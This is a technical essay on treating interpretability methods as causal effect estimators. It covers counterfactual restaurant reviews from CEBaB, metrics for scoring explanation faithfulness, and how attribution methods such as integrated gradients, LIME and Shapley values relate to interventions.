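# Interpretability methods as causal estimators, and testing their faithfulness with approximate counterfactuals

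## Why an explanation of a model is a causal claim

Interpretability research tries to work out why a trained machine learning model produces the outputs it does. Most current models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. An engineer can print out every step, but the printout is almost useless for understanding why the model turned down a loan application. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which are procedures for assessing how much a feature of the input, or a concept that people can name, matters to the output of the model under study (the explained model). Researchers use some methods to divide the output among the words of the input, and others to find directions in the network's internal activity or erase information from it. These methods have little mathematics in common, so their results are hard to compare. One way to compare them is to treat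 every explanation as an estimate of a causal effect, and to check the estimate against what the explained model does when its input changes.

### A review with a rude waiter

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its dataset of restaurant reviews with a toy example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The review praises the food and ambiance, complains about the service and doesn't mention noise. Its label is four stars out of five. Suppose a model trained to predict star ratings also outputs four, and someone attributes the missing star to the service.

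That explanation is right only if the model would output a higher rating had the service been good and the evening otherwise the same. It isn't enough that the word "rude" occurs in the text, or that reviews with rude waiters tend to get low ratings. The toy example includes a version with a friendly waiter, labelled five stars, but the labels represent the judgement of human readers. If the model outputs four stars for both versions, the explanation is false of this model, even if it sounds plausible.

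In the doctoral thesis *Interpreting and Aligning Large Language Models*, D'Oosterlinck (2025) also treats explanations of image classifiers as causal claims. Someone who says that a classifier answered "dog" because it detected a tail and paws is claiming that the tail and paws caused the answer, and can test this by cropping out the paws. In *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020) give the example of a rejected credit applicant who asks whether the answer would have been the same for someone of another race or gender. They hold that methods based on correlation cannot answer this question.

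A causal claim also has to specify a comparison, because the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause (Holland, 1986, *Statistics and Causal Inference*). In the toy example, the label drops from four stars to two if the lobster is terrible, and to three if the review doesn't mention the lobster. Excellent food therefore adds two stars relative to bad food and one star relative to no mention of food. A single figure for "the importance of food" doesn't show which comparison was made.

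### Faithful or merely plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drives a model's behaviour, while plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* because many researchers conflated them. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but misdescribes the model, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

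Jacovi and Goldberg also reject asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked better and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

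Jacovi and Goldberg write of the model's "reasoning process" but concede that the field has no standard definition of it. The causal reading instead compares an explanation with something measurable, the change in the output when the input changes. However, two networks could compute the same ratings by different internal routes, and a test on outputs would not distinguish a correct account of the route from a wrong one. This limitation matters little for the claim about the waiter, which is a claim about the rating. Comparing predicted and actual changes also shows how large an explanation's errors are. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since an explanation simplifies the model, and so loses information and will go wrong on some inputs.

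### Encoded is not the same as used

Much of what researchers believe about the inside of language models comes from probes. Researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, on the explained model's internal activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether the service was good. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of models, points out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. For example, a model whose rating depends only on the food may still encode whether the service was good. A successful probe is therefore not enough to establish the stronger belief recorded in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique, that a linear probe reveals features the original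 model uses.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the inference by making a property useless for the task. Their networks learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers filtered a large training set to keep only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. They trained networks on these pairs, then probed the networks for tense. They ran the same test for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object. The probes recovered the three properties with 72 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained on an equal amount of unrestricted data. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, since probes on networks that started from random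 vectors reached only 60 to 70%.

Those networks were small, but the gap also appears in larger ones. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, into separate features and switched off groups of equal size. Switching off features that the probe shared with the model flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. So probes find some of what a model uses, but we need an intervention to learn which part. Probes can also miss information that affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet replacing those activations flipped the model's answer.

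*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed erasing a property from a model's activations after a probe has found it there, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports such a test on small networks trained on strings of balanced brackets. Probes could recover how deeply each bracket was nested, but erasing the directions they relied on had almost no effect on behaviour.

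### Causal vocabulary for the review

Statisticians distinguish between setting a variable to a value and selecting cases in which it already has that value. With restaurant reviews, selection means collecting the reviews with rude waiters and averaging the model's ratings for them. An intervention, written do(service = bad), makes the service bad regardless of what it would otherwise have been. Suppose a model considers only the food, and outputs four stars when a review praises it and two when a review criticises it. Suppose also that 80% of the reviews with friendly waiters praise the food, but only 20% of those with rude waiters do. The model's average rating is then 3.6 stars in the first group and 2.4 in the second. This difference of 1.2 stars looks like an effect of the service, but intervening on the service alone would not change the model's output.

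Such a pattern usually comes from a confounder, a variable that influences both the concept under study and the text or output. For example, a competent restaurant owner hires both good cooks and polite waiters, so good food and good service tend to occur together. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) built a case where the truth was known. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's answer, so colour had no effect. Yet TCAV, an explanation method that looks for a concept's direction inside the network, gave colour a score of 1.0, compared with zero when the colours were evenly spread.

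The estimand is the quantity we want to know, and the estimator is the procedure that computes a guess at it from data. The difference between two group averages is a good estimator of how far ratings differ between reviews with friendly and rude waiters, but a poor estimator of what better service would have done to the rating of the lobster review. When a method doesn't state its estimand, users can mistake its output for an estimate of the quantity they care about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds the condition that the estimand be identifiable, meaning that the available data could determine it. If every rude waiter in the dataset worked in a restaurant with bad food, no number of reviews would separate the effect of the service from that of the food.

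To decide what else should change when the service changes, an analyst needs an account of how reviews come about, called the data-generating process. Abraham and colleagues start with a particular diner's evening, which affects the food, service, ambiance and noise. These four concepts shape the text, which is the model's input. They are mediators, variables through which the evening has part of its effect on the text. One concept can also mediate the effect of another. If slow service lets the food go cold, part of the effect of bad service runs through the food. To estimate the total effect of service, the analyst has to hold the confounders fixed and let the mediators change. Goyal and colleagues assumed that one concept can be changed without changing the others, but noted that this might fail, for example when concepts are mutually exclusive.

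A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a single case, such as what this diner would have written about the same evening if the waiter had been friendly. The standard method for computing one, set out in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026), is to infer the background factors from what happened, change the one variable, and work out the consequences. This requires a complete causal model of the process, including how diners decide what to write about an evening.

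### The review that does not exist

Nobody has such a model for restaurant reviews, and observation cannot fill the gap. Holland writes *Y*<sub>t</sub>(*u*) for the outcome of a unit *u* under a treatment and *Y*<sub>c</sub>(*u*) for its outcome under the alternative. The causal effect on that unit is the difference,

*Y*<sub>t</sub>(*u*) − *Y*<sub>c</sub>(*u*),

and one can only ever observe one of the two terms. He calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend it on the old one. A light switch seems easier, since one can flick it and look, but even there the conclusion rests on an assumption, that the light has not been going on and off by itself.

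An engineer can run the explained model on any text, and a deterministic network always returns the same output for the same text. But the diner had one evening and wrote one review, so we can't observe what she would have written if the evening had gone differently. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) also attributes the difficulty to the missing counterfactual input, since the neural network itself is fully observed.

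Replacing "rude" with "friendly" in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" does not produce the counterfactual needed to measure the effect of service. The result, "Excellent lobster and decor, but friendly waiter", is odd English because "but" no longer marks a contrast, so the model's response would mix the effect of the service with the effect of the oddity. In longer texts, a concept spreads well beyond the words that name it. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, discuss a news article about a politician and expect that a classifier could still identify the politician with the name deleted. This difficulty is specific to concepts. To find out only what the model outputs without the word "rude", one can delete the word and run the model.

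Holland describes two ways around the problem, and both depend on assumptions that no data can test. One is to assume that another unit, or the same unit at another time, would have responded in the same way. Substituting another diner's review, with the same food and decor but good service, assumes that the two diners would have described the same experience in the same way. Asking someone else to rewrite the original review assumes that this person would change what the diner would have changed. The other way is to estimate an average effect over many units. This works well when treatments are randomly assigned, but diners are not randomly assigned good or bad service. Researchers therefore use approximate counterfactuals, which are texts that stand in for the one that does not exist. People write these texts, language models generate them, or researchers find them by searching the dataset.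 Researchers can compute the counterfactual exactly only when they specify the whole causal model themselves.

A small, overlapping group of researchers turned this idea into a research programme. In 2019 Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect for image classifiers and used a generative model to approximate the counterfactual images. Amir Feder, one of those colleagues, then applied the idea to text. Feder and colleagues judged counterfactual texts too hard to generate with the tools of 2020, so they instead trained the classifier's internal representation of the text to lose one concept while keeping the likely confounders. They also wrote that the field needed datasets for comparing methods. In 2022 Abraham and colleagues, including Feder, provided one by having crowdworkers rewrite real restaurant reviews. D'Oosterlinck, a joint first author of that work, generalised the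 approach in his thesis. He treated each explanation method as a function that takes a model, an input and a described change to one concept, and returns a predicted change in the model's output. The method's error is the difference between that prediction and the change observed when the model is run on an approximate counterfactual.

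## The effect to be estimated, and how a wrong estimate is scored

Suppose a model sorts restaurant reviews into three classes: negative, neutral and positive. For "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" it outputs the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). For the version with a friendly waiter it outputs (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Subtracting the original output from the new one gives the effect of the change, (−0.1, −0.3, 0.4). The probability of "positive" rose by 0.4, of which 0.3 came from "neutral" and 0.1 from "negative". The entries of an effect always add up to zero, because the probabilities in each output add up to one.

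### Three effects and the questions they answer

This difference is an estimate of the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE). Take a review *x* that a diner wrote after an evening *u*, on which the concept *C* had the value *c*. Abraham and colleagues define the effect of changing *c* to *c*′ as

ICaCE(*x*, *c* → *c*′) = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*′), *U* = *u*] − *f*(*x*),

where *f* is the explained model and E stands for an average. The average is there because the same diner, after the same evening with a friendlier waiter, could have worded her review in many ways. In practice researchers have one counterfactual text, *x̃*, and compute the empirical ICaCE:

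*f*(*x̃*) − *f*(*x*).

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, use a slightly different definition, which conditions on the text of the review instead of on the evening. The lobster review doesn't mention noise, so the restaurant may have been quiet or loud. Under the definition of Abraham and colleagues, the counterfactual must keep the actual noise level of that evening, even though nobody knows what it was. Gat and colleagues instead average the effect over all the evenings that could have led to this text.

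The causal concept effect (CaCE) describes the model's behaviour over the whole population of inputs:

CaCE(*c* → *c*′) = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*′)] − E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*)].

This effect can be estimated from pairs of texts in two ways. Abraham and colleagues average the empirical ICaCE over the pairs in their dataset that differ by the change from *c* to *c*′. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) compares a version with *c*′ to a version with *c* for every text in the dataset, whatever the text's original value, and averages the results. The two averages can differ when a concept matters more in some texts than in others. If service mostly affects the model's output for short reviews, and most of the available pairs are short, the first method will overstate the effect for reviews in general.

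A concept with several values has several CaCEs. Suppose that, on average, going from bad to good service raises the probability of "positive" by 0.40, going from bad service to no mention of service raises it by 0.25, and going from good service to no mention lowers it by 0.15. Averaging over all changes in both directions would give zero, because the effect of going from good to bad is the exact opposite of the effect of going from bad to good. Abraham and colleagues therefore also define an absolute CaCE, which drops the signs before averaging over the pairs of values:

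absolute CaCE(*C*) = average over pairs {*c*, *c*′} of |CaCE(*c* → *c*′)|.

For service this is (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) / 3, or about 0.27. Goyal and colleagues had handled concepts with many values by choosing one value as the base and averaging the signed effects of changing it to each of the others. With "no mention" as the base, good service adds 0.15 and bad service subtracts 0.25, for an average of −0.05. This average makes service look almost irrelevant, although the model responds to it strongly.

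The ICaCE is used to explain why the model gave a particular review its output. The CaCE measures how better service would change the model's outputs in general, and the absolute CaCE measures how much service affects the model's outputs in general, regardless of direction.

Abraham and colleagues built their test on the ICaCE because they consider it most practical to ask about an actual input. Goyal and colleagues preferred averages, which they considered more informative about a model's overall robustness and whether to deploy it. The choice affects which explanation methods do well. Suppose there are only two reviews, and better service shifts the output by (−0.1, −0.3, 0.4) for one and doesn't change it for the other. The average effect is (−0.05, −0.15, 0.2). A method that reports this average for both reviews estimates the CaCE perfectly but gets the effect on each review wrong.

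Averaging can also hide an effect completely. If better service shifted the model's output by (−0.1, −0.3, 0.4) for half of the reviews and by (0.1, 0.3, −0.4) for the other half, the CaCE would be zero, even though the model responds to service every time. The absolute CaCE would also be zero, because it takes absolute values only after averaging over reviews. Toker and colleagues also compute a sensitivity score that avoids this problem by summing the absolute entries of each text's effect (0.8 for the lobster review) before averaging over texts.

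### Whether other concepts may change too

Recall the model that rates restaurants by the food alone, and suppose that slow service let a diner's food go cold. If the service had been prompt, the diner would have praised the food, and the model would have output four stars instead of two. So the total effect of the service on this output is two stars. The direct effect holds the food as it was, and is zero. In symbols, the direct effect is

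E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*′, *M* = *m*), *U* = *u*] − *f*(*x*),

where *M* stands for the mediators and *m* for the values they had on the actual evening. The ICaCE as defined above is a total effect, since it fixes the background and the concept under study, and lets everything downstream of that concept take whatever value follows.

Both numbers are correct, and which one a person needs depends on the question. One of the datasets Toker and colleagues built contains personal statements by job applicants. In its causal model, gender influences an applicant's quality label only through mediators such as education and work experience. An employer who wants to know whether a screening model reacts to gender itself needs the direct effect. A researcher who wants to know how much of a gender gap in education ends up in the model's decisions needs the total effect.

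Test sets differ in whether they measure total or direct effects. Toker and colleagues measure total effects. They change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it, and then have a language model write the new text. The CaCE of Goyal and colleagues amounts to a direct effect, because they assume that concepts can change one at a time. The crowdworkers who rewrote reviews for Abraham and colleagues also had to change one aspect of the meal and hold everything else constant, so the rewritten reviews yield direct effects. These equal the total effects if the food, service, ambiance and noise don't influence one another, but can differ if, for example, slow service spoils the food.

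An explanation method can therefore lose points for estimating the wrong effect, even if its estimate is accurate. For the diner with the cold food, a method that correctly reported a direct effect of zero would be two stars off when scored against the total effect. Gat and colleagues make the choice of effect explicit when they prompt a language model to write counterfactuals. The prompt lists the confounders, which must stay unchanged. Estimating a direct effect requires adding the mediators to that list.

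The size of an effect depends on how the inputs are generated, even when the classifier is fixed. Goyal and colleagues discuss a classifier that detects bicycles in street photographs, and ask whether the presence of cars affects its answer. One could paste the same picture of a car into many photographs, or consider the natural process by which cars end up in them, along with the roads and traffic lights that surround cars. The classifier may respond differently to these two interventions, so Goyal and colleagues' notation for the CaCE includes the process that generates the images as well as the classifier.

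### Three distances

Write *r* for the reference effect, which comes from running the explained model on a test pair, and *e* for the effect that an explanation method predicts for the same input and the same change. The ICaCE-Error is the average distance between them over the *n* test pairs:

ICaCE-Error = (1/*n*) Σ dist(*r*<sub>i</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub>).

Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Let ‖*r*‖ be the length of an effect, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the lobster review this is √0.26, or about 0.51. The distances are then

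cosine distance = 1 − (*r* · *e*) / (‖*r*‖ ‖*e*‖),

L2 distance = ‖*r* − *e*‖,

norm difference = | ‖*r*‖ − ‖*e*‖ |.

Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two effects. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The norm difference depends only on their lengths, and the L2 distance depends on both. The table scores five possible explanations of the lobster review, whose reference effect is (−0.1, −0.3, 0.4). The last column adds each estimate to the original output, which gives what the model would output for the friendly waiter if the explanation were right. The model's actual output in that case is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

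| Estimated effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference | Implied output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.05, −0.15, 0.2) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.15, 0.35, 0.5) |
| (0.4, −0.1, −0.3) | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| (0.1, −0.44, 0.34) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | (0.3, 0.06, 0.64) |
| (0, 0, 0) | undefined | 0.51 | 0.51 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) |
| (−1, −3, 4) | 0 | 4.59 | 4.59 | not probabilities |

The estimate (−0.05, −0.15, 0.2) is half the true effect, yet its cosine distance is a perfect 0. Cosine distance alone therefore does not reveal that the explanation understates the importance of service by half. The estimate (0.4, −0.1, −0.3) has a norm difference of 0 because it has the same three magnitudes as the true effect, but in the wrong places. It implies that a friendlier waiter would make the model classify the review as negative. The norm difference is of little use by itself, but it helps show why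 a method has a high L2 error.

L2 is the only one of the three that is zero just when the estimate is exactly right. Its weakness is that a single number can stand for different mistakes. The estimate (0.1, −0.44, 0.34) has the same L2 error as the half-sized one, 0.25, but it wrongly implies that the friendly waiter makes "negative" more likely. The three distances are connected by the identity

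L2² = (norm difference)² + 2 ‖*r*‖ ‖*e*‖ × (cosine distance),

so an L2 error consists of an error in size and an error in direction, and the error in direction counts for more when the effects are large. For the half-sized estimate, all of the error is in the size. For (0.4, −0.1, −0.3), all of it is in the direction.

Scoring the whole vector is stricter than scoring only the class that the model originally predicted. The predicted class for the lobster review was "neutral", whose probability fell by 0.3. The estimate (0.4, −0.1, −0.3) puts that fall at 0.1, so on that class alone it looks like a mild understatement. The mistake is visible only in the other two classes. Kumar (2026) also argues for measures that cover all output classes in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*.

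None of the three distances accounts for the order of the classes. If a model with five classes goes from certain of one star to certain of five stars, the effect has length √2, the same as if it had gone from one star to two. An explanation that predicts a move to two stars when the model moves to five gets the same error as one that predicts a move to four. For star ratings, one could instead compare the predicted and actual changes in the average rating, but this would not show how the probabilities moved.

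Abraham and colleagues report the three distances separately, and write that the best choice depends on whether a user cares more about the direction or the size of effects. Toker and colleagues report the mean of the three. By that measure, the half-sized estimate scores 0.17 and the estimate with the wrong direction scores 0.79, which is a sensible ordering. But the mean is hard to interpret because it adds quantities on different scales and counts errors of size twice, through the L2 distance and the norm difference. Toker and colleagues also average within each concept change before averaging across changes, so a change with few test pairs counts as much as one with many.

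### Effects close to zero

Sometimes the most useful thing an explanation can show is that a concept, such as an applicant's race, has no effect. Cosine distance is a poor measure in this case. It is undefined if the true effect or the estimate is exactly zero, and it means little if the true effect is tiny. For example, if the true effect is (0.001, −0.001, 0) and the estimate is (−0.001, 0.001, 0), both mean "no effect" in practice, but the cosine distance between them is 2, the worst possible. An average over many such pairs would mostly measure noise.

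L2 and the norm difference are both close to zero when two tiny effects are compared, as they should be. But if most effects in a test set are small, a method that always estimates no effect gets a low error even though it provides no information about the model. In a test set where 90% of the pairs have no effect and 10% have the effect of the lobster review, this method would have an average L2 error of 0.05.

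Something like this seems to have happened in the experiments of Abraham and colleagues, who trained GPT-2, an early language model, to sort reviews into three classes. When the concept-direction method TCAV was used to explain this model, its cosine error was 1.00, no better than random guesses, but its L2 error of 0.52 tied for the lowest of the seven methods. By the identity above, at a cosine distance of 1 the L2 error can be this close to the norm difference, which was 0.51, only if the estimates or the true effects are very short. TCAV's outputs were therefore probably near zero, which would explain its low L2 error.

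An L2 error should therefore be compared with the score of a method that always predicts zero, which is the average length of the reference effects. One could also report cosine distance only for pairs whose reference effect exceeds some threshold, but the results would then depend on the threshold.

### Scores on arbitrary scales

Many explanation methods are not designed to predict a change in probability. TCAV, in the version that Abraham and colleagues tested, reports how steeply each class score rises as the internal activations move in the direction of a concept. That slope depends on the scale of the activations and the length of the concept vector, so its size can't be read as a change in probability. In the last row of the table, for example, the estimate (−1, −3, 4) has the right proportions, but its L2 error is nine times that of an explanation that predicts no effect.

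Multiplying an estimate by a positive number does not change its cosine distance, so this metric solves part of the problem. However, it is computed separately for each concept change, so a method could have a cosine distance of 0 for every change and still be wrong about whether food matters more than service. If a method gives a single number per concept instead of one per class, cosine distance only shows whether the sign is right.

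Gat and colleagues propose a weaker requirement called order-faithfulness. An explanation method is order-faithful if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger true causal effect. They regard this as a necessary condition for faithfulness, and prove that, under their assumptions, methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet it. In their example, judging whether a hiring model is fair requires knowing whether it gives more weight to gender than to experience, and a correct ranking is enough for that.

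Toker and colleagues turned the requirement into a score. For one text, two concept changes have reference effects *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> and estimated effects *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>. They compute the share of classes for which *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub> and *e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub> have the same sign, then average this share over texts and then over pairs of changes. A higher score is better.

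In the lobster review, let *r*<sub>1</sub> be the effect of the friendly waiter, (−0.1, −0.3, 0.4), and suppose that replacing the excellent decor with lousy decor has the effect *r*<sub>2</sub> = (0.1, 0.1, −0.2). The difference *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub> is (−0.2, −0.4, 0.6), with signs (−, −, +). A method that multiplies every effect by ten gets the same signs and scores 1. A second method returns (−0.05, −0.15, 0.2) for the waiter and (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) for the decor. Its difference is (0.05, −0.2, 0.15), with signs (+, −, +). These signs match the reference in two of the three classes, so the method scores 0.67.

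The measure subtracts one reference effect from the other. Both contain the model's output on the original text, so this output cancels, leaving only *f*(*x̃*<sub>1</sub>) − *f*(*x̃*<sub>2</sub>). The same holds for any explanation method that subtracts the original output from the output on some stand-in text. This is useful because a method then gets no credit for having access to the model's output on the original.

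The score counts two changes whose effects on a class differ by 0.001 as much as two whose effects differ by 0.6, so where many effects are nearly equal, a large part of the score depends on noise. It also compares signed effects rather than importance. If one change raises the probability of "positive" by 0.1 and another lowers it by 0.4, the second is more important but has the lower signed effect. A method that reports importance without a sign, as 0.1 and 0.4, would be scored as putting the two in the wrong order, even though it measures their importance exactly.

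Toker and colleagues use a separate, global score for methods that rank concepts by their overall importance. To get each concept's reference score, they sum the absolute entries of the CaCE over all classes for each change in the concept's value, then average over the changes. The global score is the share of concept pairs that the explanation method puts in the same order as the reference scores. If the reference scores are 1.2 for food, 0.8 for service and 0.3 for noise, and a method outputs 5 for food, 2 for service and 4 for noise, it orders two of the three pairs correctly and scores 0.67. Because the reference scores come from the CaCE, a concept that pushes the model in opposite directions on different texts can rank last in the reference despite having large effects on individual texts.

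### What guessing would score

Kumar proposes a sanity check for measures of faithfulness, which should rate explanations that use random concepts as less faithful than explanations that use real ones. Earlier measures built on complex surrogate models, which stand in for the explained model, failed this check. The corresponding step for the ICaCE-Error is to work out the score of a method whose estimates contain no information about the effect.

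Abraham and colleagues included a random explainer, whose estimate is the difference between two random probability vectors. Its expected cosine distance is 1, because any guess is as likely as its exact opposite. Its L2 error and norm difference depend on the number of classes and the size of the true effects. For BERT, its L2 error was 0.94 with five classes and 0.60 with two. An L2 error of 0.60 is therefore no better than guessing for BERT with two classes, but it was the best result any method achieved for GPT-2 with five classes.

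A method can do better than random guessing on one distance and worse on another. For BERT with five classes, the concept-erasure method INLP had one of the best cosine distances, at 0.59, but its norm difference of 0.73 was worse than the random explainer's 0.67.

Random vectors are also too weak a baseline for methods that look up or generate a stand-in text. The estimated effect and the reference effect both subtract the explained model's actual output on the original text, and this shared term makes them point in similar directions even if the stand-in is useless. Suppose that a method uses no information about the friendly waiter and picks a text for which the model outputs one third for every class. The estimated effect is (0.13, −0.17, 0.03), and its cosine distance from the true effect is 0.55, which is far better than 1, although the method has predicted only that the probability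 of "neutral" would fall.

Gat and colleagues included a baseline that shows this in real data. It picks a random review with the wanted value of the concept, such as good service, and ignores all other similarities to the original. Across five explained models, its average cosine error was between 0.54 and 0.64. It presumably beats random vectors partly because of the shared term and partly because reviews with good service tend to get better ratings. A matching method with a cosine error of 0.6 may therefore have gained nothing from its search for similar texts.

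Random guesses should score 0.5 on order-faithfulness, because each sign is right half of the time. Yet Toker and colleagues report some far lower scores, such as 0.10 when a language model wrote the counterfactuals used to explain Llama-3.1 on their medical dataset. Ties are probably the cause. If the method had ranked effects backwards instead, reversing its answers would give a score of 0.90, which is hard to believe. When the explained model gives the same output for two stand-in texts, the estimated difference is zero and has no sign, so it cannot match a positive or negative reference difference. A method that produces many ties can therefore score well below 0.5 without being systematically wrong, so 0.5 is a fair baseline only when ties are rare.

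The global score also averages 0.5 for random rankings, but for seven concepts its standard deviation is about 0.16. Two of Toker and colleagues' datasets have seven concepts to rank, and therefore 21 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring concepts changes the score by about 0.05. A method could easily score 0.62 for a single explained model by chance. Ruling out chance requires a score above roughly 0.8 or consistent results over several models.

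## Feature attribution methods read as estimators of input effects

Feature attribution methods give each input feature, such as a word, a pixel or an applicant's income, a number for its share in the model's output. They rarely predict how the output would change if the feature were different, so users have to infer that themselves. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that every interpretability claim should name its estimand and its intervention class, which is the set of manipulations the claim is about. Five popular attribution methods differ mainly in which manipulation they use.

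### Five formulas

Write *f* for the explained model, *x* for an input with features *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, and *x*′ for a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. The gradient for feature *i* is the limit of

[*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i</sub> + ε, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>) − *f*(*x*)] / ε

as ε shrinks to zero. The implied intervention nudges one feature and holds the others still. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, observe that the numerator is an individual causal effect, as long as the input features do not cause one another. So the gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes, but it may be badly wrong about large ones.

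Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> dα.

In integrated gradients (IG), the intervention moves all the features together from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*, and IG<sub>i</sub> is the part of the resulting change in *f* attributed to feature *i*. The parts add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. This total is the effect of replacing the baseline with the input, but IG<sub>i</sub> need not equal the effect of changing feature *i* alone.

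LIME fits a simple model to the explained model's behaviour near one input. As Moraffah and colleagues describe it, LIME perturbs the input, for instance by blanking out patches of an image, runs the explained model on the perturbed copies, and weights each copy by its closeness to the original. In the simplest linear version it then chooses the coefficients *w* that minimise

Σ<sub>z</sub> π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *w*<sub>0</sub> − Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>*z*<sub>i</sub>]²,

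where *z*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the copy keeps feature *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and π(*z*) is the weight. If the weighted copies keep or drop each feature independently, *w*<sub>i</sub> is the average effect of restoring feature *i* while the others are present or absent at random.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. To explain a model, one starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in output when it joins. The Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

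φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where *N* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* have their actual values. Each difference in the second bracket is the effect of an intervention on feature *i*, but in most of them the other features don't all have the values they have in the input being explained. Shapley values also satisfy completeness. SHAP is the best-known implementation, and ConceptSHAP applies the same formula to concepts.

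A partial dependence plot describes the model over a whole dataset. It shows

PD<sub>i</sub>(*a*) = average over the rows of *f*(*a*, other features as in the row),

so the intervention sets feature *i* to *a* in every row and leaves the other columns alone. The difference PD<sub>i</sub>(*a*) − PD<sub>i</sub>(*b*) is an average effect, the counterpart of the CaCE for a single input feature.

### Two small models

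We explain two models, each with two features, at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). The first outputs *x*<sub>1</sub>·*x*<sub>2</sub>, so it needs both features. The second outputs min(1, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>), so either feature is enough. Both output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The table gives the figure for *x*<sub>1</sub>, which by symmetry is the same for *x*<sub>2</sub>.

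| Quantity | *x*<sub>1</sub>·*x*<sub>2</sub> | min(1, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output if *x*<sub>1</sub> alone is removed | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, weight falls to a quarter per dropped feature | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Partial dependence from 0 to 1, with *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 in half the rows | 0.5 | 0.5 |

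In the first model, the feature added first contributes 0 and the feature added second contributes 1. The second model reverses these contributions. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models. Integrated gradients also gives each feature 0.5, by averaging the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Along this line, the gradient of the first model, the product, rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the gradient of the second is 1 for the first half and 0 for the rest.

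Someone who reads 0.5 as the effect of removing a feature is therefore wrong by 0.5 in both models, in opposite directions. Computing the attributions more accurately would not remove this error, because completeness requires the two attributions to add up to 1. The features play identical roles, so any complete method that treats them alike must return 0.5 for each.

The gradient matches the effect of removing a feature here only because of the shapes of these two functions. For *x*<sub>1</sub>²·*x*<sub>2</sub>, the gradient for *x*<sub>1</sub> would be 2, although removing *x*<sub>1</sub> still lowers the output by 1. In the second model, the zero gradients could also suggest that neither feature matters, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

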